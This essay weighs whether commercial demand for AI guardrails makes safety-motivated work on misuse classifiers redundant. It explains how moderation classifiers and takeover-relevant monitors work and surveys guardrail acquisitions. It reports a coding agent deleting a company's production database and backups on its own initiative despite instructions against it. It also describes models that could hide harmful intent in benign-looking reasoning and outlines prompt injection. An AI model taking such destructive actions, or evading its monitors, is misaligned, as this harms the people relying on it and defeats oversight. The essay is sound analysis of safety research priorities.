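# Does commercial demand for AI guardrails make safety-motivated work on misuse classifiers redundant?

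## What AI filters and monitors check, and who runs them

Companies that offer AI systems to customers pay for software that filters users' requests and the systems' answers. Some people who work to prevent AI catastrophes conclude that the market is already handling misuse, and that they should work instead on monitoring AI systems that might themselves try to take power. Whether they are right depends first on what the software does, because "guardrail" can refer to at least four kinds of system, built against different adversaries.

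### How a misuse classifier works

A misuse classifier is a model that checks whether a user's request or an AI's answer helps someone do harm. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023 for anyone to download, is a convenient example because Meta published how it works. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took a small general-purpose model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further solely to sort messages into safe and unsafe.

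A developer's application sends Llama Guard one block of text with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI's reply, a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the format for the answer. Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories on the next line. Like any language model, it gives every possible next word a probability before it picks one. The probability that its answer begins with "unsafe" serves as the score, as Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains for a later version. The developer sets a threshold, and any message that scores above it counts as a violation. For example, a message that scores 0.5 is a violation if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.7.

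The developer then decides whether the application blocks the message, logs it and lets it through, or sends it to a human reviewer. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on practices among the large AI developers that belong to it, also lists ending the user's session and, in severe cases, contacting law enforcement. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the period of GPT-4, describes how a user whose requests repeatedly trigger the filter may get a warning, then reduced access or a ban.

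Llama Guard classifies requests and replies separately, because users mostly ask for things and AI systems mostly provide them. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from the zoo. The reply falls under criminal planning, even though the question is safe.

Criminal planning was one of six categories in the first version. The others were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts, with responses, for training and evaluation. Of these, 3,915 fell under criminal planning and only 166 under guns and illegal weapons, which also covered explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents.

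Llama Guard 4, the latest version, followed in April 2025. It has 12 billion parameters and takes images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. The default list in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* now has fourteen categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice (financial, medical or legal), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. One category and part of another cover catastrophic misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause mass harm. Indiscriminate weapons includes nerve gas, anthrax and atomic warheads, while non-violent crimes includes hacking and malware along with fraud, burglary and drug dealing. Llama Guard is also no longer the strongest model of its type. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu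 and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for several newer models.

Developers can adapt Llama Guard by editing its list of unsafe content categories, which is included in the prompt with every request. A service that gives medical information can delete "specialized advice", and a bank can add its own category. To train the model to apply only the listed categories, Inan and colleagues took conversations that contained unsafe content, removed the matching category from the list, and changed the correct answer to "safe". If a new category description doesn't work well enough, developers can add two to four examples per category or retrain the model on their own data.

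But rewriting the list does not give the model knowledge it lacks. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Korean university KAIST and the company KakaoBank, discusses a user who asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants help with misleading accounts. A general classifier may well miss the financial meaning and let the request through.

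Lowering the threshold at which a classifier flags a case raises both its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The Frontier Model Forum notes that systems with high recall often refuse harmless queries and slow the product down, which users notice at once, whereas they rarely notice a harmful request that the classifier missed.

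The base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are harmful, matters as much as either figure, and it depends on the traffic rather than the classifier. Nearly half of the prompts in the Llama Guard dataset broke a rule, but the share in ordinary traffic is far lower. Where harmful requests are very rare, even a classifier with a small false positive rate can raise many more false alarms than true ones. Somebody then has to read the flagged requests, or the service has to refuse a lot of innocent people.

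### Four systems, four adversaries

Detection methods don't reliably show which kind of system is in use. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers can use the same methods against misuse and against misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Systems are better distinguished by who or what is trying to evade them, who operates them, and who gets hurt when they miss something.

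Llama Guard is a general moderation model, which classifies many kinds of harmful content. Most of the people it has to stop are ordinary users who don't try hard to get around it. The developer who chooses to install it also operates it. When it fails, the failure may harm the user (for example, someone looking for ways to self-harm), someone the output defames, or the developer's reputation. It protects only where the operator wants protection. Clifford observes that people who run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can often disable its filters by changing a few lines of code.

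Enterprise guardrail products are software that companies buy to check the inputs, outputs or actions of their AI applications against set rules. They often include a moderation model as one of several components. Meta gives away a tool of this general type, LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several guard models and was released with Llama Guard 4, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*. The adversary might be a customer who coaxes a shop's chatbot into revealing another customer's order, or an outsider who hides instructions in a document or web page that the AI will read, an attack known as prompt injection. The company that buys the product runs it, and has a clear reason to pay for it because the company and its customers bear most of the damage if it fails.

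Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, face more determined adversaries when they try to keep those models from helping with weapons or large cyberattacks. These adversaries may spend days looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in some detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules on permitted and forbidden content, and generated the classifiers' training examples from it.

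In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads each answer together with its question, and then split the work into two stages. The first stage screens all traffic using little compute and passes anything suspicious to a second stage that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal; in one version, it passed on about a tenth of all traffic. To limit the nuisance to users, the researchers set the second-stage threshold so that this classifier on its own would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They then paid people to attack the system.

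In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. An outside vendor cannot see that activity in a closed model, so the developer has to run the probe itself. A failure would most harm members of the public who may never have used the product. The developer would also face lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but its losses would not necessarily be proportional to the harm to the public.

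A takeover-relevant monitor watches an AI for signs that it is deceiving its operators, sabotaging work or escaping their control. The AI is usually an agent, meaning it acts through tools, for instance by running commands or sending email. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. The user may be entirely honest, and the adversary, if there is one, is the model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that more sophisticated models may learn to write notes that appear benign while concealing harmful intent.

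OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents that its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's latest monitor performed perfectly in tests where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI said the tests are easier for the monitor than real work in several ways. If a monitor like this misses something, the developer is harmed first, but everyone is harmed in the worst case, where an AI escapes control altogether.

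Some tools don't fit neatly into one of these groups. Meta's AlignmentCheck reads an agent's chain of thought, as a monitor relevant to AI takeover would, but it looks for signs that a prompt injection has turned the agent away from the user's request. It monitors the AI in order to stop outside attackers, as the guardrail products do.

### One deleted database, three possible causes

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The database held live customer data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Some rental firms then could not find the records of people who were arriving to pick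 up cars.

According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It used a digital key that was meant for a limited function but had much broader permissions, and there was no confirmation step to stop it. Such accidents still happen with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a working database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

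Suppose a user had asked for the deletion. Owners may delete their own databases, and none of Llama Guard's fourteen categories covers the request, so a moderation model would have no basis for flagging it. The guardrail product should check whether this user has the right to delete this data and ask for confirmation. The request would become cyber misuse, which the frontier developer's classifier is meant to catch, only if the database belonged to someone else and the user wanted help breaking in.

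If the agent had instead picked up the instruction from a web page, a different part of the guardrail product would have to catch it. Llama Guard's template covers only two speakers, the user and the agent, so it has no place for a web page. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how Meta defends its personal agent, Muse, against this kind of attack. The engineers assumed that an attacker might already have influence over the agent through the data it reads. They run the agent in an isolated compartment, withhold real credentials from it, and route all its contact with the outside world through a gatekeeper that it cannot override. Separate classifiers inspect the traffic to and from the model for both prompt injection and what Meta calls frontier risk, so a single product can contain two of the four systems.

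By the agent's own account, neither of these things happened at PocketOS. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces a message in which the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had decided to do so by itself, to fix the credentials. A model's later explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of the cause, and the article also mentions that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". But if the model did choose the deletion, the monitor that watches the AI is the one that should have raised the alarm, even though the choice looks like a mistake rather than a bid for power.

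A guardrail product could also have stopped it by holding every deletion until a person confirmed it, whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. The agent must be unable to ignore such a rule. The PocketOS agent already had written instructions against destructive commands, and Techzine concludes that instructions in prompts do not work as enforceable controls. Commercial guardrails can therefore stop some of an AI's own misbehaviour, but only when it is a single action that somebody thought to forbid. A rule against deletions would not catch an agent that quietly weakened a security test or copied a key for later use. Each step might look like ordinary work, so only a monitor that follows the agent's actions from start to finish has much chance of noticing.

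## The argument that a funded problem needs no further help

People who want to leave misuse to the market usually agree that somebody should stop AI systems from helping with weapons, but they doubt that one more researcher or dollar would achieve much. Their reasoning comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where time or money does the most good. Effective altruists look for neglected problems, meaning those that receive few resources relative to their size.

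### The formula and its hidden assumption

Neglectedness is one of three factors that effective altruists multiply together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The first factor measures the size of the problem, the second its tractability, and the third its neglectedness. Hours of work can be used instead of dollars.

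The third factor falls as funding grows. An extra $100,000 raises the budget of a $1 million field by 10%, but that of a $100 million field by only 0.1%. If the two problems are equally large, and a 1% increase in resources solves the same share of either, the donation does a hundred times as much good in the field with less funding.

The second condition is demanding. It holds at every level of funding only if progress grows with the logarithm of spending, which means that each doubling of the budget brings as much progress as the one before. Going from $64 million to $128 million would have to bring the same progress as going from $1 million to $2 million. Research may often look roughly like this, because people tend to do the easiest and most valuable things first.

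For other problems, the last dollar does as much good as the first. Suppose a million people need a treatment that costs $1,000 each. When the budget is $10 million, a 1% increase pays for 100 more people, or 0.01% of the problem. When the budget is $100 million, a 1% increase pays for 1,000 more people, or 0.1%. The third factor has fallen tenfold, but the second has risen tenfold, so the two changes cancel out.

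A large budget is therefore evidence that an extra dollar does less good, but it isn't proof. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the money has already bought the most useful work, and on which spending we count. If a bank buys a filter to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice, counting the purchase as spending on "AI misuse" would make the problem look less neglected, even though the filter wouldn't make anyone safer from a biological attack.

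### Three meanings of "not neglected"

Someone who calls a problem "not neglected" may mean that others already spend a lot on it, that extra work now achieves less than earlier work did, or that others would do the same work if the safety-motivated person didn't. The last claim is about the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it.

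In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments, foundations and other public-interest institutions on which research to support. They give two separate reasons for supporting work that companies neglect: more of the easy gains are likely to remain, and the money is less likely to pay for something that companies would have done anyway.

An imaginary example shows how one of the three claims can hold without the others. Suppose companies spend a billion dollars a year on filters against rude answers and leaked customer records, while only three people in the world test whether filters recognise questions about pathogens disguised as ordinary laboratory work. The problem looks well funded if all of this counts as guardrail spending, but a fourth tester might find as many holes as the third did, and if no customer asks for such tests, nobody else will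 do them.

Taking a job can also add little when a problem is poorly funded. Suppose one developer has money for a single tester and two equally good applicants. The work is valuable, but whoever takes the job changes almost nothing by taking it, because the other applicant would have done the same work. A donor who paid for a second post would change more.

The AI researcher David Krueger, discussing risks with structural causes, objected to the idea that people can ignore a real problem because others will address it. He distinguished between a problem that "won't be neglected" and one that is "currently neglected". He argued that foreseeing a danger is not enough when it results from a social dilemma, in which each party has reasons to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Krueger was not writing about misuse classifiers, but the distinction applies to them. If a developer would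 otherwise build a filter two years from now, building it today adds two years of protection.

### The four premises

Applied to misuse classifiers, the argument has four premises. Different evidence bears on each.

1. *Buyers and regulators pay for misuse filters.* Sales figures, contracts and legal texts can test this. The premise would be false if companies that buy guardrails mainly wanted something else, such as control over who can see which data, and if the law left misuse filters optional.

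2. *What they pay for is what prevents catastrophic misuse.* Here the evidence has to come from testing the products. If commercial filters missed dangerous requests that specialists had disguised, while the developers' own classifiers caught them, the money would be going to a different problem. The premise would also fail if good protection depended on tools that only the developer can run, such as Anthropic's linear probe.

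3. *Others would have done most of the work that safety-motivated people add.* The histories of particular projects are the best evidence: who paid for them, why, and how soon somebody else produced the same thing. It would count against the premise if companies had adopted important methods only after safety-motivated researchers developed them, with nobody else close to doing so.

4. *Nobody comparable pays for takeover-relevant monitoring.* Since OpenAI already runs a monitor on its own coding agents, this can't mean that nobody pays at all. Budgets or staff numbers similar to those for misuse would refute it, and so would a large group of customers who had started to buy such monitors.

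The conclusion is that someone who wants to reduce catastrophic risk should work on takeover-relevant monitoring instead of misuse classifiers.

Premise 3 bears most directly on whether the work is redundant. Premises 1 and 2 support it, but they don't determine whether it is true. A developer might build excellent filters because it fears lawsuits, even if no customer would pay extra for them, so premise 3 could be true even if premise 1 were false. Or customers might buy the right kind of filter but too little of it, or too late, which would leave useful work for others. Sales figures alone therefore can't show whether the work is redundant.

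The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the four premises, even if all of them are true. The premises concern who supplies the work, but the choice also depends on how large each risk is and how much one more person could do about it. Someone might accept every premise and still avoid monitoring because they believe no monitor could catch a capable and deceptive AI. A person who thinks AI takeover is by far the larger danger might choose monitoring even if they rejected all four premises.

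### The exchange under Anthropic's job advertisement

A public exchange in 2025 shows how much of the case depends on each kind of reason. Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's Safeguards team and previously worked on safety at Google DeepMind, published a post to recruit machine-learning specialists, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. Anthropic had recently activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The team's classifiers and probes ran over every turn of conversation with Opus.

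Orr described the work as hard because requests for help with a cyberattack can look very much like legitimate security work, and biology, chemistry and nuclear science all have educational uses. The team therefore wanted to combine the user's prompt and the model's response with signals from the account and any other useful information. Applicants needed a strong background in machine learning but no experience in safety.

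One reply, attributed to Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI strategy and governance and runs the site AI Lab Watch, was that most people who could do this job could do something better, such as averting risks from misalignment. He was discussing misuse through Anthropic's API, which lets outside software send requests to the company's models. Only one of his five reasons concerns how neglected the problem is.

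| Stein-Perlman's reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Misuse poses less risk than misalignment | Size of the risk |
| Misuse through an API is much closer to a solution, or at least to a cheap one | Neglectedness |
| Safeguards on an API leave out open-weight and stolen models, which account for most misuse risk | Size: how much of the risk the work can reach |
| Most of the risk from misuse through APIs comes from other companies' models | Size: how much of the risk the work can reach |
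| Misuse work at Anthropic probably won't carry over to other companies, while misalignment work might | Size: how widely the benefit spreads |

Four of these reasons would be just as strong if there were no guardrail vendors. Only the claim that a solution is on its way depends on what others will pay for, and even that doesn't require a commercial market, since the developers might solve the problem for their own purposes. Stein-Perlman doesn't mention guardrail products in his comment. He reaches the same conclusion as the market argument, but mostly for different reasons, so showing that the market is buying the wrong filters would not refute him.

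The claim that a solution is near is also hard to reconcile with the claim that other companies' models account for most of the API risk. If both are true, those companies must be making good progress, and progress at Anthropic is weak evidence of that. Orr's account of the difficulties gives another reason to doubt that a solution is near, although a recruiter who wants ambitious applicants has a reason to stress how hard the work is.

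Orr fully agreed that alignment was important but disputed the claim that misuse work would stay inside Anthropic. He argued that good practice can spread through "race-to-the-top dynamics", in which one company's safeguards push others to improve theirs, and said that Anthropic's actions had meaningfully influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research so that other companies could adopt it, and was told that Anthropic certainly planned to.

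This is the testimony of one person who was hiring for a role, but he had worked at both companies, and the mechanism is plausible. In 2026, Anthropic went on to publish the design of its two-stage classifier, which other developers can copy. The testimony doesn't show how much those developers would have done without the example. If Google DeepMind would have built similar safeguards a few months later anyway, Anthropic's influence only made them arrive those few months sooner.

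A different argument appears in a further comment attributed to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. He thought the main case for misuse safeguards was transfer, the share of the benefit of work on one problem that carries over to another, through both technical methods and the politics of getting safeguards adopted. He had no firm view on how much would transfer, but found it reasonable to think it might be comparable to the transfer from somewhat thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team.

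He added that the case was better for someone who deliberately aimed at transfer or built safeguards directly relevant to misalignment. By default, he would still send people worried about misalignment to the alignment science team or to something else aimed more directly at the problem. He therefore largely agreed with Stein-Perlman on the ranking.

Greenblatt's case would hold even if misuse itself were harmless, but it doesn't fully avoid the question of neglectedness. If another engineer would have built the same classifier, that work would have produced the same lessons for monitoring, and the safety-motivated engineer can't take credit for them. Greenblatt's condition therefore matters, because an engineer who cares only about misuse has little reason to design a probe that can also detect a deceptive model, whereas someone worried about takeover does.

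### An earlier dispute about donors' money

The same disagreement had come up when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the best models. A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, called for donors to put more money, and researchers and AI companies more effort, into adversarial robustness, a system's ability to behave correctly under deliberate attack. The post argued that misuse could lead to catastrophe, that models could not reliably refuse to help, and that a decade of research suggested there was no easy fix. In one set of attacks it cited, GPT-4 misbehaved in 46.9% of attempts and Claude 2 in 2.1%. Even in a simple image-sorting task, the most robust systems failed on three in ten inputs against an attacker with limited powers.

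Those figures predate the dedicated classifiers that Anthropic has built around its models. The post is still relevant because the companies seemed to its author to be comfortable with people being able to make their models misbehave. This amounts to a claim that the problem was neglected, which contradicts the idea that commercial pressure was already taking care of it.

Greenblatt replied that developers could manage catastrophic misuse without making the models themselves robust. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* sets out the same proposal. It assumes that a small group of would-be bioterrorists would need at least hundreds of answers from the AI, possibly thousands. The developer would remove biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the training data and check that the model was weak in the subject. People who needed a biology model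 would get a separate one behind extra safeguards. Greenblatt suggested requiring a passport or similar identification and charging, say, five times the normal price, so that nobody would use that model without a reason.

He thought that causing enormous harm through cyberattacks or mass persuasion would take a huge number of requests, so society would probably notice smaller harms first and could then restrict access.

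Greenblatt called the measures non-trivial and said it was unclear whether they would happen by default, so he was not predicting that companies would solve the problem by themselves. A tractable problem can still go unsolved, and in the formula above, high tractability raises the value of an extra dollar. A problem with a known, affordable solution that nobody has yet put in place is therefore attractive to work on, unless somebody else is about to solve it.

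Greenblatt also observed that serious harm from misuse would threaten the commercial success of AI companies. This is close to the main point of premise 3, because a company that stands to lose its business has a reason to build filters whether or not anyone sells them. But he concluded that working on misuse at a particular company would be worthwhile for someone who thought it useful for that company to become more powerful.

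Much of his scepticism about misuse work came from doubting that a competent AI assistant would make a catastrophic biological attack much more likely. He thought attackers would still need to do physical experiments and that few competent people want to kill on that scale, though he acknowledged that many people with more knowledge disagreed. He saw more risk from an AI that had escaped control, because it could supply the skill and persistence that human attackers lack. It might work for months through people it had recruited, and shutting it down might be extremely costly. Like most of Stein-Perlman's reasons, these do not depend on the market for filters.

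The original post's author partly conceded the point, saying he had not meant that robustness was the best choice for any particular person. He thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused research. But he expected the field to grow to perhaps 10,000 people later in the decade, and he doubted that the few most popular research topics could absorb them all. So even if avoiding misuse work is good advice for one researcher in a group of a dozen, it may be a bad rule for thousands, because each person who moves to monitoring makes monitoring a little less neglected.

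Guest and colleagues reach a similar view about large funders. They recommend supporting the work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to how much it makes AI systems more useful. As an institution spends more, it will use up the best opportunities and should move on to work with a less favourable ratio.

Guest and colleagues expect companies to neglect this kind of work for three reasons. First, competition pushes developers to spend on whatever gives them an advantage. Second, improvements in usefulness are easier to see and measure than reductions in catastrophic risk. Third, developers may capture much of the value of their systems while bearing a much smaller share of the harm from a catastrophe, though Guest and colleagues did not try to measure this gap.

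This last reason is compatible with Greenblatt's remark about commercial success, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a filter would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would do $10 trillion of damage and destroy the developer, a company worth $100 billion. The filter is worth $100 million to the company's owners and $10 billion to the public. The owners have a good reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on it, so the problem would look well funded. But they would have no financial reason to pay for a further improvement that cost more than it saved the company.

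A better filter can even do harm if it makes a system safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". They suggest giving regulators the power to block such releases, which more classifier research would not provide.

Their advice does not favour takeover work over misuse work. They count misuse among the large-scale risks that public-interest funders should help to reduce, and give the example of a chatbot user who wants to build a biological weapon. One of the research topics they suggest, detecting when an AI system behaves in a novel way, could reveal misuse as well as accidents. They distinguish work that companies already have strong incentives to do from work that mainly reduces large-scale risk, and misuse classifiers can be either kind. A filter that a bank would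 buy for its own protection probably needs no charitable money, but a classifier that recognises disguised questions about pathogens may need it if the customers who pay for filters rarely see such questions and would bear little of the harm.

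## What companies buy when they buy guardrails

Premise 1 is that buyers and regulators pay for misuse filters. The most visible evidence about private buyers is that larger companies bought a series of start-ups that protect or test AI applications between 2024 and 2026. Most of the acquirers sell security or networking products to other businesses. Two exceptions are OpenAI and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

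### Eight acquisitions and their prices

Outside estimates of the start-ups' prices are mostly higher than the figures the acquirers reported. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, written by an analyst at the research firm Forrester in autumn 2025, lists eight deals from the previous 18 months and puts their total above $2 billion. Six of those deals appear below, along with two from 2026.

| Start-up | Acquirer | Date | Price reported by the acquirer | Forrester's figure |
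|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed 24 September 2024 | Undisclosed | About $500 million (estimate) |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million | $650 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Completed 5 September 2025 | About $180 million | About $250 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Announced 11 September 2025 | $180 million | $180 million |
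| Pangea | CrowdStrike | Completed 26 September 2025 | $222.7 million | $260 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed in the last quarter of 2025 | About $190 million | About $300 million |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced 9 March 2026 | Undisclosed | None |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey | Announced 9 September 2026 | Undisclosed | None |

Palo Alto Networks (2025), CrowdStrike and SentinelOne disclosed their acquisition prices in filings with the US securities regulator, and F5 and Check Point (2026) gave theirs in press releases. The figures for Pangea and Lakera exclude the cash the start-ups already held. Cisco confirmed in *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) that it had completed its deal, but gave no price. Bloomberg Law reported the Promptfoo deal in *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Harvey (2026) announced the purchase of Guardrails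 AI, and its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), confirmed it the next day.

The five disclosed prices total about $1.4 billion, while Forrester's figures for the same deals total $1.64 billion. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cites an even higher estimate for Prompt Security, $250 million to $300 million, from the Israeli newspaper Globes.

Some of the difference may be pay for employees who stay on. Palo Alto Networks issued $106.5 million in share awards to replace those held by Protect AI's staff. It counted only $27.1 million of this towards the price, and the rest is pay for future work.

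### Why a purchase price is not a research budget

Most of the $1.4 billion went to the start-ups' owners, who could spend it on anything they liked, so the full sum should not be added to the resources for preventing misuse.

The acquirers also assigned little of the price to technology in their accounts. An acquirer's accountants divide the price among the assets it bought, and whatever they can't assign to a particular asset becomes goodwill. Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70.0 million, or 11% of the price. It recorded $515.8 million as goodwill, mainly for the workforce and the gains it expected from combining the products. CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million, or 6% of the price, and recorded nearly all the rest as goodwill.

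CrowdStrike estimated the $13.2 million with the relief-from-royalty method, which values a technology by how much its owner saves by not having to license it from somebody else. That value depends on how well the technology sells, not on what it cost to develop, so even this figure doesn't show what Pangea spent on research.

The money a start-up raised from investors is a better guide than its sale price to what it could spend, although that money also had to cover sales staff, lawyers and offices. CalypsoAI, founded in 2018, raised over $40 million and sold for $180 million. Robust Intelligence announced funding rounds totalling $44 million between 2019 and 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*. That total excludes a later investment by Cisco, but it is less than a tenth of what Forrester thinks Cisco paid for the company.

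Forrester's analyst thought the acquirers wanted specialists and a quick way into the market, but most of all didn't want to be the only large vendor with nothing to offer on AI security. Such rivalry can push up acquisition prices before customers have bought much. F5 told investors that acquiring CalypsoAI would not materially affect its revenue or operating results.

Vendors' market forecasts have a similar weakness as a measure of research. They predict what customers will pay for licences, and those fees cover sales, support, computing and profit as well as research. Vendors also have an incentive to forecast high, because they gain if investors expect the market to boom. The forecasts depend heavily on what counts as AI security, since a broad definition would include tools that scan model files for malicious code as well as filters for dangerous answers.

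Promptfoo, founded in 2024, says that a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use its tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). This is the company's own claim, and some of those users may not be paying. Still, so many experienced security companies probably wouldn't buy into a market with no customers. Companies do pay for guardrails, but that supports premise 1 only if the guardrails are misuse filters.

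### What the vendors promise to stop

Three of the acquirers published lists of what their new products do. The table shows how many items on those lists mention weapons or any other kind of mass harm.

| Product and source | Functions listed | Functions that mention mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI (F5) | Stopping prompt injection; stopping jailbreaks; test attacks that produce a risk score; preventing data leaks; preventing policy violations; records for audits; central oversight and policy control | 0 of 7 |
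| Lakera (Check Point) | Stopping prompt attacks; preventing data leaks; preventing content violations; test attacks | 0 of 4 |
| Robust Intelligence (Cisco) | Stopping prompt injection; stopping data poisoning; stopping jailbreaks; preventing unintended model outcomes; automated model tests | 0 of 5 |

Someone who divided the lists differently might count fourteen or twenty functions instead of sixteen, but still none would mention mass harm.

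Most of the functions protect the company that buys the product. A data leak might expose its customers' records or its own plans. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples in the material a model learns from, could ruin a system the company paid to build. A content violation can be anything the company's rules forbid, from an insult to praise for a competitor. The audit records help the company show that it has followed the law, such as the European Union's rules on data protection and AI, which F5 mentions.

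The other start-ups sold similar products. Prompt Security's platform protects workers from risky AI applications, for instance when an employee is about to paste a confidential contract into a public chatbot. CrowdStrike (2025) presented Pangea as protecting both the AI software a company develops and the AI its staff use. Protect AI's technology went into a Palo Alto Networks platform that scans models, runs test attacks and secures AI agents, according to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025).

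Sales descriptions leave things out, so these products may stop some catastrophic misuse that the descriptions don't mention. A jailbreak detector could catch a would-be bioterrorist who used a well-known trick, and a company could write its own rule against questions about weapons. But a plain question in technical language contains no trick to detect, and writing a rule doesn't provide the expertise needed to recognise such a question. Llama Guard, which is free, at least has a category for indiscriminate weapons.

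Vendors have little reason to improve how well their guardrails catch disguised dangerous questions, because customers can't easily tell whether this works. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera in push for enterprise AI* reports Lakera's claims that its product detects over 98% of attacks, wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of harmless cases, and responds in under 50 milliseconds. A customer can quickly measure the response time, and its users will soon complain about false alarms. But it may never receive a disguised question about a pathogen, so it would not notice if a competing product were much better at recognising one.

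The data vendors collect reflects the same priorities. Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password. CyberScoop reports that Gandalf has produced more than 80 million attack patterns. This data is very useful for learning how people extract secrets from chatbots, but it contains little about how a biologist might disguise a dangerous experiment.

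Customers also want guardrails that work with any model. F5 quotes the research firm Gartner advising companies to stay independent of any single AI model or hosting provider. Such a product usually has to work from the text going into and out of the model. It can't use a linear probe like Anthropic's unless the customer runs an open-weight model itself.

The 2026 acquisitions focused more on AI agents. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's testing tools into Frontier, its platform for companies to create and manage agents, so that each agent would have suitable guardrails and access to the right data. OpenAI trains frontier models and has its own reasons to prevent catastrophic misuse, but Bloomberg Law describes this purchase as a way to help corporate customers reduce the risks of using AI.

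Harvey's agents do legal work that can take hours or days. The immediate danger for Harvey is a mistake in a client's case, and it bought Guardrails AI to make its agents more reliable. Guardrails AI helps teams find where an agent strays from its intended behaviour, which is closer to monitoring the AI than to filtering users' requests. Other start-ups also monitor agents' actions, which is relevant to premise 4.

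### Why the moderation models cost nothing

Sales figures also exclude some of the most widely available filters, because their makers give them away. Besides Meta's Llama Guard, companies can download ShieldGemma from Google, Granite Guardian from IBM, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI and several safety models from NVIDIA.

Many of the filters are named after their developers' own open-weight models, including Gemma, Granite, Qwen, gpt-oss and Meta's Llama, which suggests a motive for releasing them. A business that runs one of these models on its own computers has to arrange its own filtering before it lets customers use the model. If the developer supplies a filter for free, the business saves that work and has one less reason to choose a competitor's model.

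Economists call such products complements. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises, as cheap printers increase sales of ink. Google and Alibaba rent out computers that other companies use to run their models, and IBM sells software and consulting. NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, so it can gain from almost any new AI application, whoever made the model. The explanation fits OpenAI less well, because it makes most of its money from models that nobody can download.

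This is an inference from how the companies make money, and other motives may matter too. If somebody uses Llama to do harm, newspapers will mention Meta even if Meta didn't run the system. A developer that has already built a filter for its own products can publish a version at little extra cost. Some staff who build the filters may also care about preventing harm, whether or not the company gains from it.

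Low spending on filters doesn't necessarily mean that little work goes into them. Somebody had to pay for the researchers, labelled examples and computing behind the filters that customers get for free. Free filters also make it hard for a start-up to charge much for a basic classifier, which may be why vendors emphasise speed, audit records and a single place to manage everything.

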